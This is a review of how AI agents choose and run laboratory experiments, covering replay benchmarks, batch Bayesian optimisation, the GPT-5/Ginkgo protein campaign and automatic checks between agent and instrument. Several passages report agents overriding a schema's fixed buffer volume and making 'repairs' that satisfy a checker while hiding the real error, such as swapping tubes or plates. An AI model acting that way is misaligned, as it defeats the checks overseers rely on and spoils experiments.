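The physical campaign in Toronto does not show which wells the agent would have skipped, because the researcher had every well measured. Liu and colleagues therefore had the same agent request wells from a simulated instrument, which returned the stored file for each one. They ran 23 simulated campaigns with budgets from 1 to 28 injections, and counted a campaign as successful if the agent named the best of the 28 wells, which was permanganate at its highest loading.

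No campaign succeeded with one or two injections, two of three succeeded with four, and all 14 succeeded with eight or more. The agent typically first measured the best well at about its seventh injection, against an average of 14.5 for a random order. At 15 minutes per injection, that saves nearly two hours of instrument time. The agent's reasoning offset part of that saving, taking 10 to 24 minutes per campaign when the limit was 8 to 24 injections. In the single campaign with 28 injections, the agent worked through the plate and reached the best well at its 21st. It seems to have had no reason to be selective with so many injections allowed, though one run can't establish that.

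Random order is a weak baseline. Skipping the four control wells and choosing at random among the rest would take 12.5 injections on average to reach the best well. The simple rule "measure every oxidant at its highest loading first" would have reached it by the sixth injection at the latest. That rule is easy to propose in hindsight, but a chemist might well have started that way. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the agent with a Bayesian optimiser, a fixed schedule or a greedy rule, and that they tested only one model on one plate. Their replay shows that an agent can search a plate sensibly, but it gives no evidence that the agent searches better than software that costs less to run.

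### Scrambling the results

The replay also doesn't show whether the agent learned anything from its measurements, since a model with some oxidation chemistry in its training data might try permanganate early regardless of the results in other wells. Gupta and colleagues tested this directly with BioDiscoveryAgent, an existing system that picks genes to switch off in human cells. They replayed five finished screens of more than 18,000 genes each, and the agent chose 128 genes in each of five rounds. In a second version, they shuffled the results before passing them on, so the agent received real measurements attached to the wrong genes. An agent that learns from results should then find fewer hits, the genes with a strong effect.

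The agent in this table used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other columns show what simpler methods found with the same budget.

| Screen | Agent, true results | Agent, scrambled results | Linear upper confidence bound | Gaussian process | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 110 | 139 | 23.8 |
| IFNG | 78.8 | 79.4 | 98 | 24 | 26 |
| Carnevale | 43.8 | 42.0 | 51 | 20.4 | 35 |
| Sanchez | 31.6 | 33.8 | 75 | 24.6 | 32.2 |
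| Sanchez Down | 51.8 | 57.6 | 87 | 33 | 34.6 |

Across the five screens, the agent found about 265 hits when given true results and 270 when given scrambled ones. Scrambling the results also made little difference for two small open models. The agent still beat random choice on four of the five screens, so its advantage must have come from what it already knew about genes.

Gupta and colleagues also conclude that classical methods consistently outperform the agents. Their results support this for the linear method, which beat the agent on every screen in the table. But the Gaussian process beat the agent only on IL2 and did worse than random choice on the other four screens. A laboratory that replaces its agent with a badly matched optimiser could easily get worse results.

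The team's own method divided the work between a language model and a simple program. The model named five promising genes per round, and the program filled the batch with their nearest neighbours. With Claude Sonnet 4, this method found 179 hits on the IL2 screen, compared with only 76 when random genes replaced the model's suggestions. The model's knowledge clearly helped, even though the program made most of the picks.

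### Do newer models learn from results?

Recent studies conflict on whether language models reliably learn from experimental results, and Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) call the question open in *Biology-in-the-loop*. The team assembled 1,389 gene screens at Genentech and built a system in which a language model chooses which genes to test in the first three of ten rounds. A smaller model, trained on past screens to respond to results, chooses in the remaining seven. The combination found 27.7% of the hits after testing about 5% of the genes, more than language models found alone.

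*FGSS-BO* (2026) describes a system in which a language model maintains hypotheses to guide a Bayesian search. In an October 2026 test on data about growing retinal cells from stem cells, scrambling the results behind those hypotheses made no detectable difference to the best outcome. However, the test had only six paired runs, and the rest of the system still saw the true results, so it could have missed a modest effect.

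*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (Zeng and Luo, 2026) provides the closest comparison with a fixed rule. Zeng and Luo replayed 36 sets of protein measurements, starting with 96 measurements and adding 96 more in each of six rounds. Depending on the test, Claude Opus 5 adjusted the rule for choosing proteins, the statistical model that predicted their quality, or both, but it did not choose proteins itself. Zeng and Luo then scored the statistical model by how many of the truly best proteins in a held-back test set it placed in its top 96.

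| Who set the choosing rule | Did Opus 5 edit the statistical model? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | No | 0.349 |
| Fixed upper confidence bound | No | 0.383 |
| Opus 5 | No | 0.377 |
| Opus 5, every round | Yes | 0.391 |
| Opus 5, once at the start | Yes, once | 0.390 |
| Fixed upper confidence bound | Yes | 0.406 |

Opus 5 did no better than the fixed formula at deciding what to measure, and six rounds of feedback did no better than one recommendation at the start. Opus 5 did help when it improved the predictions that the formula used to choose. The gain was 0.023 (95% confidence interval 0.009 to 0.037), but it came from an exploratory comparison. A small benefit from repeated feedback also remains possible. Still, the test used a current model and a realistic budget, and the result fits the division of labour that Gupta and colleagues arrived at with much older models.

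### Google's sticky molecules

An agent might notice that it is maximising the wrong thing, which a fixed formula cannot do. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026) gives the best example, from work at Google in which an apparent improvement failed its controls. Aptamers are short strands of DNA that fold up and bind to a target. Google's agents designed about 1,000 per round for three rounds. The laboratory made them, mixed them with magnetic beads carrying the target protein, and sequenced whatever stuck.

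For the protein myoglobin, the second round looked like a success only in the raw numbers. The share of molecules that the beads enriched at least twofold rose from 6.5% to 12.4% to 29.9%. The laboratory had also tested the molecules on bare beads and on other proteins. After correction for the bare beads, the hit rate among new designs had fallen from 10.2% to 3.7%. Of the molecules that bound anything in the comparison across proteins, only 19.1% were specific to myoglobin, down from 75.0% in the first round. The agents had filled much of the pool with G-quadruplexes, compact folds that guanine-rich DNA forms, and these were sticking to almost everything.

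Cutts and colleagues report that an agent worked this out from the sequencing counts without human input. For the third round, the agents moved 72.3% of the new myoglobin designs to other shapes, and those shapes produced 180 of the round's 184 hits. The hit rate rose to 33.5% and specificity recovered to 72.4%.

An optimiser given the raw counts would probably have kept selecting the sticky molecules. Cutts and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on early data without the bead correction, and it learned to score runs of guanine favourably, then ranked later pools backwards. The agents had the advantage of being able to change what counted as a hit, but they depended completely on the control measurements. Without the bare beads and the other proteins, even an excellent analyst would have had little reason to doubt the second round.

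The episode is weaker as evidence that agents beat other methods. The team did not compare them with an optimiser, a human team or an agent given scrambled results on the same budget, so it is unclear how much of the recovery a person with the same corrected data and a simple script would have achieved. The team tested only eight candidates individually, all against its other target, thrombin, and six showed binding that rose with concentration. People still reviewed the sequences and supervised the robots, as 张 notes.

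### Which experiment should come first?

In all these tests, somebody else had already decided what kind of experiment to run. Working scientists also have to choose the kind, such as whether to repeat an assay, test a mechanism or move to a new cell line. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested agents on 20 such decisions, built from real laboratory records, and graded them against what the laboratory did next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Across the five agents tested, the pass rate was 47% on criteria that required identifying something and 21% on those that required choosing, committing or ranking. None of the five met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

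In one task, a compound that kills cells had also switched on a signalling pathway unusually early, and nothing in the records showed whether the pathway caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. When the team told GPT-6 Astra to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred alongside the effect, its score rose from 4 of 20 to 15 of 20. Similar one-sentence hints corrected all five failed decisions on which the team tried them. The agents apparently had the knowledge but needed to be told which question to answer.

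LabBench's results warrant some caution because its publisher, Gamow Labs, sells this kind of data and benefits if models look deficient. Each agent also had only one attempt per task, and the laboratory's own decision may not have been the best one. But the gap between analysing and choosing is large, and it agrees with Zeng and Luo's finding that Opus 5 was more useful for improving predictions than for picking measurements.

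Agents are therefore fairly good at suggesting where to start and, with proper controls, at working out why a round went wrong. They are less reliable at searching widely and at putting the decisive experiment first. They are probably also weak at deciding when to repeat a measurement. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) reports that agents misallocate measurements when results are noisy, and most of the tests above could not have detected this. Autonomous Science Bench forbids repeats, and a replayed gene screen usually has only one recorded value to return. In a real laboratory, measuring a surprising well again is often the best use of the money.

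A physical campaign would settle most of this question if it gave an agent, a well-tuned Bayesian optimiser and a hybrid of the two the same candidates, controls and budget, and allowed repeats. A fourth group would use the same agent but give it scrambled results. Such a campaign need not be expensive. Google's aptamers cost about $3 each to make and test, so adding an optimiser with its own 1,000 designs would have cost roughly $3,000 a round.

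## Why do batches make a bad decision more costly?

An agent that sees each result before choosing the next experiment wastes only one experiment when it chooses badly, but wet laboratories usually run many experiments at once. A plate has 96 or 384 wells and moves between instruments as a unit, so a half-empty plate ties up the machines about as much as a full one. Scientists mix a stock solution once and share it among all the wells, because separate stocks would cost more and add variation. A reaction that needs 20 hours in an incubator takes that long whether it runs alone or with 383 others. When several projects share a plate reader, each plate waits in a queue, so scientists would much rather run one full plate than make 96 visits with one well each.

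### Ninety-six runs on three schedules

Suppose a laboratory can do 96 runs, each with a 20-hour incubation. If it splits N runs into equal batches of b, it can use results to change the plan at N/b − 1 points. Suppose also that a fault, such as a stock at half strength, is present from the first run, and that somebody would recognise it after seeing three results.

| Schedule | Points at which results can change the plan | Runs lost to the fault | Total incubation time |
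|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 95 | 3 | 80 days |
| Four rounds of 24 | 3 | 24 | 80 hours |
| One full plate | 0 | 96 | 20 hours |

The full plate finishes 79 days before the one-at-a-time schedule, so laboratories accept the risk. Running three wells first and the other 93 afterwards can be a good compromise, because it takes 40 hours and loses only 3 runs to this fault. But it protects only against faults that three wells can reveal. A silent failure ruins all 96 runs on every schedule, because nobody knows to stop.

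A poor choice of experiments does similar damage. An agent that searches the wrong family of alloys can change course after a few disappointing runs if it does them one at a time, but only after the first 24 if it works in batches of 24, and not at all if it runs every experiment in a single batch.

How much a laboratory loses by learning from results less often depends on how many rounds it can run. *Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization* (2025) compared batch sizes on computer test problems and found that larger batches generally made slower progress per evaluation, because the optimiser chose many points before updating its model. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a method for designing molecules, found no clear relation between batch size and final result for batches of 5 to 40, though it ran each setting only five times. But that method was allowed 1,000 evaluations, so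 even in batches of 40 it could update its model about 25 times. A laboratory running four rounds of 24 can use new results to change its plan only three times.

### Why the best candidates can make a poor batch

The Bayesian optimisation described earlier scores each candidate separately. A laboratory could fill a plate with the 96 highest-scoring candidates, but the review *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) warns that this may produce a cluster of similar candidates around one predicted optimum. If that prediction is wrong, all the candidates in the cluster fail.

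The remedy is to score the batch as a whole. One common score for a single candidate is its expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would beat the best result so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. Wang, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Parallel Bayesian Global Optimization of Expensive Functions*, use a version for batches that Ginsbourger and colleagues proposed in 2007. For results where higher is better, it is

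batch expected improvement = E[ max(0, max(f(x₁), …, f(x_q)) − f*) ]

Here f* is the best result so far, f(x₁) to f(x_q) are the unknown results of the q candidates, and E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities that the surrogate model assigns to them. The inner maximum means that only the best result in the batch counts, so a second success adds nothing unless it beats the first.

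Suppose the best yield so far is 60%. Reaction A has an equal chance of giving 70% or 50%. Reaction B uses almost the same recipe and will succeed exactly when A does. Reaction C uses different chemistry and has an equal chance of giving 68% or 50%, independently of A. Alone, A and B each have an expected improvement of 5 points, and C has 4. Choosing the top two from a ranked list would therefore put A and B on the plate. But if A fails, so does B, so the expected improvement from running both is still 5 points. For A and C together it is 7, because half the time A adds 10 points, and a quarter of the time A fails and C adds 8.

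Real candidates are seldom exact copies, but a second one still adds less when the two results are correlated. If two candidates are each predicted to equal the current best, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10 points, testing either one alone gives an expected improvement of 4.0 points. Testing both gives 6.8 points if their results are independent, 6.0 if the correlation is 0.5, and 4.9 if it is 0.9.

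*Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a shortcut that laboratories often use because the formula is hard to compute for large batches. The software picks the best single candidate, assumes a result for it, refits the model and picks again until the batch is full. In the example, it would pick A and assume a result of 60%, the predicted average. The refitted model would then predict exactly 60% for B too, so B would have no expected improvement left and C would go in the second well.

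Using imaginary results to choose a batch spreads the experiments out, but it cannot correct a model that is wrong about the chemistry. *Hybrid Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2012) tested one version of this method on eight benchmarks, in batches of 5 and 10. It was competitive with the other batch methods but consistently worse than choosing one experiment at a time. Very large batches also make it harder to find points that are both uncertain and different from one another, which is partly why *Diversity-Aware Batch-Mode Active Learning for Efficient Sampling in Data-Driven Constitutive Modeling* (2026) stopped at four per batch.

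A language model that only lists the candidates it ranks highest makes no such calculation. The result can be like that of the nuclease trial in Autonomous Science Bench, where Sonnet 5.5 found plenty of active enzymes but too few families. Wen and Liu also guard against this in their catalyst campaign by counting at most 28 successes from any one library of compositions.

### Replicates, controls and position on the plate

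A batch has to include whatever scientists will need to interpret it, since nobody can add a control once the reactions have finished. Replicates take up the most space. If errors in different wells are independent, averaging n replicates divides the typical error by √n, so four replicates halve it. Running four replicates of each condition also cuts the number of conditions that fit on the plate by three quarters.

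With more than one round, a laboratory can choose which recipes to replicate. With 312 wells, it could test 280 recipes once and then retest the best eight four times each, instead of testing 78 recipes four times each. If it runs everything on a single plate, it has to replicate the bad recipes too, because it does not yet know which they are.

Whether repeats are worthwhile depends on the noise and on how close the best candidates are to one another. *Explore or Confirm?* simulated campaigns of 15 rounds with four wells each and a measurement error of 7.3%. On an artificial data set with many candidates nearly tied for best, a simple scripted strategy did best with one repeat per round. On two real protein data sets it did best with none, and repeats helped only when the noise was about four times higher for one protein and eight times higher for the other. Language models repeated measurements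 either too often or too rarely. On the artificial data, Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75 to 94% of their wells for repeats. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14%, and in 78% of its campaigns it had measured its final pick only once.

Replication doesn't correct an error that all the replicates share. A weak stock weakens all four wells equally, and a bad position on the plate can do the same. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives an example of a layout to avoid, with controls in the first column of a 96-well plate and treated samples in the second. Suppose the treatment does nothing, but evaporation at the edge makes column 1 read 20% higher than column 2. The eight controls average 120 and the eight treated wells average 100, so the treatment appears to reduce the signal by 17%. Because the replicates in each column agree closely, the false result looks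 more certain.

This layout confounds position with treatment, because the two vary together and their effects cannot be separated. The Toronto plate had the same weakness, since its oxidants were in rows and its loadings in columns. Its main conclusion still held because permanganate outperformed the other oxidants by far more than position could plausibly explain. The weakness would have mattered if the oxidants had differed by only 15%.

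The usual protection is to assign samples to wells at random. *High-resolution, genotype-free mapping of genetic variation with CRI-SPA-Map* did this for yeast colonies, which grow larger at the edge of a plate, and then used a statistical model to subtract the effects of row, column and plate. A random layout can still put most of the controls near an edge by chance, so *Omixer*, a software tool, generates 1,000 random layouts by default and keeps the one in which the biological factors are least correlated with technical factors such as plate and position.

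Another protection is to keep samples out of the wells near the edges. *Protocol for high-throughput compound screening using flow cytometry in THP-1 cells* suggests filling the outer two rows and columns of a 384-well plate with salt solution. Doing this on all four sides takes up 144 wells, or 37.5% of the plate, and those wells are wasted if position doesn't affect the results. *Novel Bead-Based Epitope Assay is a sensitive and reliable tool* describes a team that fully randomised two plates, found no systematic effect of position, and from then on put replicates side by side, which was quicker and reduced the chance of dispensing mistakes. An agent could do the same, but only if somebody allows it to use the first plates to test for position effects.

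### GPT-5 and 480 plates

The largest published example of an agent working in batches is a campaign that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026. It concerned cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. Scientists break open bacteria, mix the resulting liquid (the lysate) with DNA that encodes a protein, and add salts, buffers, energy sources and building blocks. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how GPT-5 chose the mixtures to minimize the cost per gram of a green fluorescent protein.

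Each 384-well plate held 78 compositions in four replicates, which took up 312 wells. Another 48 wells, in the first three columns, were for known amounts of the pure protein, and the remaining 24 were available for positive and negative controls. Ginkgo's staff, not GPT-5, fixed the plate format, layout, standards, controls and number of replicates in a schema, a formal template that software checks designs against. The schema also listed the permitted reagents and their allowed volumes. The staff wrote the robots' protocols too. GPT-5 decided which ingredients went into the 78 compositions and how much of each. The team had it produce twice as many designs as they needed, because some failed the checks.

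People also set the objective and the "experimental guardrails" in advance, Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty says in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026).

The campaign had six steps, and people changed something before or during most of them.

| Step | Plates | Compositions | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Reformulated stocks to reduce variation |
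| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Gave GPT-5 the results of Step 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Began adding reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Improved the DNA and lysate; gave GPT-5 the internet, a computer, a rival team's paper and fuller data |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Kept a similar approach |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Selected designs with a rubric that experts had written |

Smith and colleagues give totals of 480 plates and 29,527 compositions, although their figures for the separate steps add up to 28,008. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives broader totals of 580 plates and more than 36,000 compositions. Based on the 480-plate total, the campaign averaged 80 plates per step, with five points between steps at which results could change the plan. Working in batches was almost unavoidable, because testing 29,527 compositions one after another, at 20 hours each,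 would take 67 years.

The first problem was in the stocks. In early notebook entries from Step 0, GPT-5 flagged variation of more than 40% between replicates on the same plate. Ginkgo's staff tested the stocks by hand for precipitation and dispensing errors. They diluted several so that the dispenser, which moves tiny droplets with sound, could transfer them more accurately. They also switched to a maltodextrin with shorter chains and made the tyrosine stock more alkaline, so that less would fall out of solution. The median variation per plate fell to 17%. At 40% variation, the team would have needed about 22 replicates to match the precision of four at 17%. GPT-5 helped by pointing out the problem, but choosing better compositions could not have solved it.

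Queues also made incubation times vary. The reactions were supposed to incubate for 20 hours, but when the laboratory was busy some stayed in for up to 30. Some sets of plates were instead incubated for 6 hours with shaking, depending on which incubator was free. Each plate had its own set of recipes, so a longer incubation could make a whole group of recipes look better or worse than they were. GPT-5 did not receive the actual incubation times until Step 3.

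Smith and colleagues found fundamental design flaws in only two of the 480 plates, which is a good result for the schema, but both cases show how a batch repeats a small mistake across many reactions. On one plate, GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of buffer to make room for other reagents, and the reactions exceeded their intended volume. The team then tightened the schema. On the other, GPT-5's code converted nanolitres to microlitres incorrectly, so every well received only glucose and ribose, and no protein formed. This error spoiled every composition on the plate, whereas testing one well at a time could have exposed it as soon as the first well produced no protein.

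Reviewing designs before running them gave no clear benefit. In Steps 0 to 2, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored each plate design. The best recipes came from both high- and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in Steps 3 and 4, when the team selected designs without scoring them.

### How much of the saving came from GPT-5?

The best recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 that a team led by Michael Jewett had reported, and it produced 27% more protein per litre. That is a real improvement, but the campaign's design makes it hard to tell what caused it. The largest gain came in Step 3, just after the team running the campaign had changed the DNA, the lysate, and GPT-5's tools and data, and had given GPT-5 Jewett's paper. Rerunning one plate of Step 2 recipes with the new DNA and lysate would have helped to show how much of the gain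 came from better materials rather than better choices.

The published prices allow a partial answer. Jewett's recipe cost $1,676 per litre and the best new one about $1,283, a saving of $393. At most $143 of that came from salts, buffers and other reagents, because they cost no more than that in the old recipe. The rest came from using less lysate and DNA, and the standard protocol gave every well the same amount of both. GPT-5's recipes still had to make more protein from less lysate, and they did, but Ginkgo had also improved the lysate.

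Buntz reports that Jewett considers the new recipe "broadly similar" to the earlier one and finds it hard to tell how much the published work helped GPT-5. But GPT-5 had suggested replacing some expensive ingredients with cheaper precursors before it saw the paper, a substitution central to Jewett's own savings. OpenAI acknowledges that the campaign optimised one protein in one system, and that people were still needed to improve protocols and handle reagents.

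### Experiments that take half a year

In Ginkgo's laboratory, a wasted plate used up about a day of incubation and some reagents, but other experiments last for months. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) simulates a greenhouse with four compartments, which an agent runs for one year. A crop occupies a compartment for 180 days. The agent sets six conditions, such as temperature and hours of extra light, and cannot change them after planting. If it stops a crop early, it loses the crop. At the end of the year it recommends one set of conditions, which the benchmark scores by profit per square metre in three other years of weather.

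A laboratory with several independent units can start and finish experiments in them at different times. The software chooses a new experiment whenever a unit becomes free, while accounting for the experiments still running. The materials review calls this asynchronous optimisation. In SlowLab, an agent could plant two compartments in January, watch them grow, and use the readings to choose conditions for the other two in spring. This schedule produces fewer crops, because a compartment first planted in spring has no time for a second crop that year.

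Ding and Feng tested three inexpensive models on 48 simulated sites and compared them with a Bayesian optimiser that did stagger its planting.

| Method | Profit, euros per square metre |
|---|---|
| Bayesian optimiser | 33.62 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 29.62 |
| Standard grower setting, no experiments | 29.34 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.02 |

After a year of experiments, the models ended up about where a grower would have started. In 94 to 100% of the campaigns that allowed readings during the season, they waited for the first crops to finish before planting anything new. They therefore ran the greenhouse as two batches, so results could change the plan only once. Only one of the 288 campaigns included an early stop.

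Ding and Feng also ran every method without access to readings during the season, and none did significantly worse, not even the optimiser designed to use such readings at mid-season. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that waiting was to blame. An extra decision point helps little if the information available by then doesn't predict the outcome, and in this simulation the final harvest figures seem to have contained most of the useful information.

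Part of the gap between the optimiser and the language models came from the starting point. The optimiser began from the standard grower setting, which the language models did not have, and used a statistical model fitted to practice sites. It gained 4.28 euros over the grower setting, while the language models gained 1.27 to 2.65 euros over their own first guesses. Classical software can also do badly. An earlier, plain optimiser without that starting point scored 7.30 euros below the grower setting on the pilot sites, which is worse than running no experiments.

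The result may not carry over to stronger models or real greenhouses. The simulator failed its check against real temperature and humidity records, and the gap shrank sharply when Ding and Feng assumed that more heat passed through the side walls. To test whether the models had merely misread their results, they used other methods to make new recommendations from the evidence in finished campaigns. Even the optimiser's final step improved the recommendation by at most 1.67 euros on average, against gaps of 3.99 to 5.60, so most of the loss seems to have come from where the models started and which crops they chose to plant.

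## What can automatic checks between agent and instrument catch?

Catching a mistake before the run starts wastes the least, because a batch repeats the mistake in every well. An automatic check is fixed software, outside the model, that accepts or refuses a proposed action by rules that people set in advance. Ginkgo's schema is one kind. A laboratory can place several such checks between the agent and the instrument and back them up with safety circuits and cameras.

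### One faulty request

Suppose an agent should add 2 microlitres of enzyme to well C5 of a 96-well plate, but instructs the instrument to add 20 microlitres to well C15 at a pipetting speed of 900 microlitres per second. The plate is still sealed, and the enzyme tube holds only 15 microlitres.

The software first checks the request against a schema, which lists the fields a request must contain and the values each may take. The plate has only 12 columns, so the software rejects well C15 and the agent changes it to C5. But 20 microlitres is an ordinary volume, so the software accepts it despite the tenfold error.

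The next check is a state machine, which records what stage the work has reached and permits only certain steps from there. When the plate is in the "sealed" state, the agent must get the seal removed before it can dispense.

The software then tries the request on a digital twin, a computer model of the bench that records where every plate is and how much liquid each tube holds. The simulated pipette runs out of enzyme and draws air, so the software rejects the request again. This was a clue that the volume was wrong, but the agent picks a fuller tube instead of correcting the volume, and the request passes with the error still in it.

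After that, the command reaches the device driver. The driver may have a maximum speed, such as 300 microlitres per second, and reject any faster command, whichever program sent it. It has no information about what the well contains.

A hardware interlock is a physical switch or circuit that can stop the machine whatever the software does. For example, if a technician has opened the enclosure, the interlock can cut power to the arm, which protects the technician's hand but not the enzyme.

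Once the pipette is moving, a camera can check for physical faults. Suppose the pipette draws up a bubble and delivers only 12 microlitres. If the camera doesn't detect the bubble, well C5 ends up with six times the intended amount of enzyme, even though every earlier check worked as designed.

Some systems prevent bad commands by having software, rather than the agent, write the device commands. In *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent describes the formulations and measurements for an experiment. Software checks the description against the state of the laboratory, turns it into commands, and checks again as it sends them. The team ran a conductivity experiment this way in a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan. *LabCompiler* (2026) describes a similar translator, which leaves to people any step the machines cannot do.

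### What 95.6% compliance means

In *BioProAgent*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a state machine to make an agent draft a protocol, have it reviewed, write machine code, have that checked, and repair whatever fails, in that order. A language model reviews the science. A fixed rule engine then compares each command with a registry of limits for 22 instruments, such as the top speed of a centrifuge. If a command breaks a limit, the state machine sends the agent back to repair the code, and nothing can run until the code passes.

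The team tested this on 41 tasks in which an agent turned written procedures from synthetic biology into instrument code. BioProAgent scored 95.6% for physical compliance. ReAct, a common agent design that alternates reasoning with tool calls, scored 21.0% with the same underlying model, Gemini 3 Flash. ReAct had access to the same rule engine, but nothing forced it to use it. The score for each task is

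compliance = max(0, 1 − 0.2 × critical errors − 0.05 × warnings)

and the published figures are averages. A procedure with one critical error, the kind that should halt a run, therefore still scores 80%. An average of 95.6% could mean that 9 of the 41 procedures contained a critical error each, or that none did and most had one warning. It does not mean that 95.6% of the procedures were safe to run. The rule engine that did the scoring was also the one BioProAgent used for its repairs, so the figure shows how well the agent satisfied its own checker.

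The comparison with ReAct also overstates the benefit of the state machine. Many of ReAct's failed runs stopped without producing any code, which probably accounts for part of its low score. When the team asked Gemini 3 Flash directly for the code, without an agent design, its compliance was higher than BioProAgent's.

| Method, all with Gemini 3 Flash | Physical compliance | Parameter accuracy |
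|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 99.6% | 28.7% |
| ReAct | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Reflexion | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| AutoGPT | 91.1% | 46.8% |
| BioProAgent | 95.6% | 61.0% |

Liu, Wang and colleagues explain that direct requests produced simple, cautious code that broke few rules but got many settings wrong. An agent could score well on compliance by attempting very little. BioProAgent's real advantage is in parameter accuracy, which a language model judged by comparing the settings with a reference answer. BioProAgent scored 61.0%, so many settings were still missing or wrong in code that mostly obeyed the rules.

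The team also planted errors in 30 pieces of code. BioProAgent repaired 90% of them and the three other agent designs repaired none, although a larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, repaired 93.3% when simply asked. Some of BioProAgent's repairs are worrying. In one, the code set a centrifuge to spin at 25,000 g for 15 minutes, above the rotor's limit of 15,000 g. The agent lowered the speed to the limit but didn't change the time. How far particles settle depends roughly on force multiplied by time, so the sample would get only 60% of the intended treatment unless the spin was extended to 25 minutes. In another, the code referred to a nonexistent container called "new_plate", and the agent substituted an existing one, "plate_1". If the experiment needed an empty plate and plate_1 was in use, the repair would ruin two experiments. Like the switch to a fuller enzyme tube, these changes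 turn an obvious error into one that no later check will catch.

All of these tests ran in simulation, so they show nothing about bubbles, evaporation or worn pipettes.

### Digital twins at Google and Argonne

To catch an empty tube or a plate with its lid on, the software needs a record of the bench that persists between runs, because instrument limits cannot reveal either problem. Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, describe VERID, a system built by Google that keeps such a record as a digital twin. Before any block of commands can run, VERID tests it on a copy of the twin, fast-forwarding through incubations and tracking volumes, pipette tips, positions and elapsed time. VERID checks the block again when the agent sends it to the robot, because the bench may have changed in the meantime.

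Google tested VERID with food dyes and water, using an agent based on a preview version of Gemini 4 Argon. In one test, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips span at least 72.0 millimetres but the trough is 71.2 millimetres long, so the simulator rejected the move and prevented a collision. The simulator accepted the agent's next approach, which was to mix the dye with seven tips and leave the eighth dry.

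But mixing coated the insides of the seven tips with concentrated dye, which later washed off into the wells and added 4.9 microlitres to an intended 12. The eighth tip was the only accurate one, but it looked faulty because its readings were at least 28% lower than the others. The agent found the cause by repeating the mixing with the first tip kept dry instead of the eighth, and the apparent fault moved to the first tip. The agent diagnosed the problem well, helped by the twin's record of which wells were ready to use. The simulator could not have predicted the problem because it does not model liquid clinging to plastic.

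The simulator also accepted a plan for a series of twofold dilutions with the tips at the very bottom of the wells. Dense dye stayed at the bottom, and some tips pressed against the plastic and became partly blocked. For three of the four dyes, each step diluted the liquid only 1.4- to 1.5-fold. If that continued for all 11 steps, the last well would have about 1/60 of the starting concentration instead of 1/2,048. The agent suspected poor mixing, but a human operator found the full explanation by watching a side-view video. Raising the tips by 1.5 millimetres and changing the mixing brought the dilution to between 1.92- and 1.99-fold per step.

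Agents can also discover limits that nobody has programmed. In an unsupervised test, an agent identified mixtures of dyes using a camera and one plate. It worked out from its own inconsistent results that very small transfers were unreliable, and it left notes for its successor. The first agent finished with an error score of 307, and its successor scored 58 on the next challenge (lower is better). With two other agents, which each had to plan everything in one go, the error rose from 142 to 162 despite a similar handover. With one run of each, this is weak evidence that the notes helped. The notes were only advice, and the limits would become an automatic check only if somebody put them into the software.

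*PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin at Argonne National Laboratory that models robots and plates as solid objects. It detects collisions, missing plates and positions that an arm cannot reach, and returns each error to the language model in plain English. It does not simulate liquids or reactions, so a researcher still reviews every protocol that passes. Among other things, the researcher checks whether the model spoiled the experiment while fixing a physical error, as happened with BioProAgent's centrifuge.

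### Assay rules and a camera

Some mistakes stay within the instrument's limits but ruin a particular kind of experiment. PCR, a method for copying DNA, normally includes a control well with no DNA to copy. If the robot uses the same tip for a DNA sample and then for the control, the control may show a false signal.

Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, wrote down 22 rules of this kind. Before a run, a language model checks the robot's code against the rules. The team tested five models on 24 protocols, 13 of which contained a planted error. Two of the 11 protocols assumed to be correct, both taken from the manufacturer's tutorials, turned out to contain a real error. All five models found every planted error. Each raised one to three false alarms on the nine correct protocols, whereas without the rules, four of the five raised six to eight. Fixed software that searched the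 code for patterns associated with errors missed five errors, most of them because it could not follow the program's logic.

This is a good result for combining a model with written rules. But every planted error broke one of the 22 rules, so the test did not measure how AEGIS handles mistakes that no rule covers. And because a language model reads the code, the same code could pass one day and fail the next, which would not happen with fixed software.

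During the run, AEGIS uses a webcam pointed at the pipette of an Opentrons OT-2, an inexpensive robot with no sensor to detect whether it has drawn up liquid. Software measures how far four images of each transfer differ from 26 normal ones. On recorded transfers with the larger pipette, this method caught 23 of 36 planted failures. It caught only one of six air bubbles, and it raised false alarms on 6 of 10 normal wells. Failures made up over half of this test. If only one transfer in 100 failed, the same rates would produce about 90 false alarms for every failure caught.

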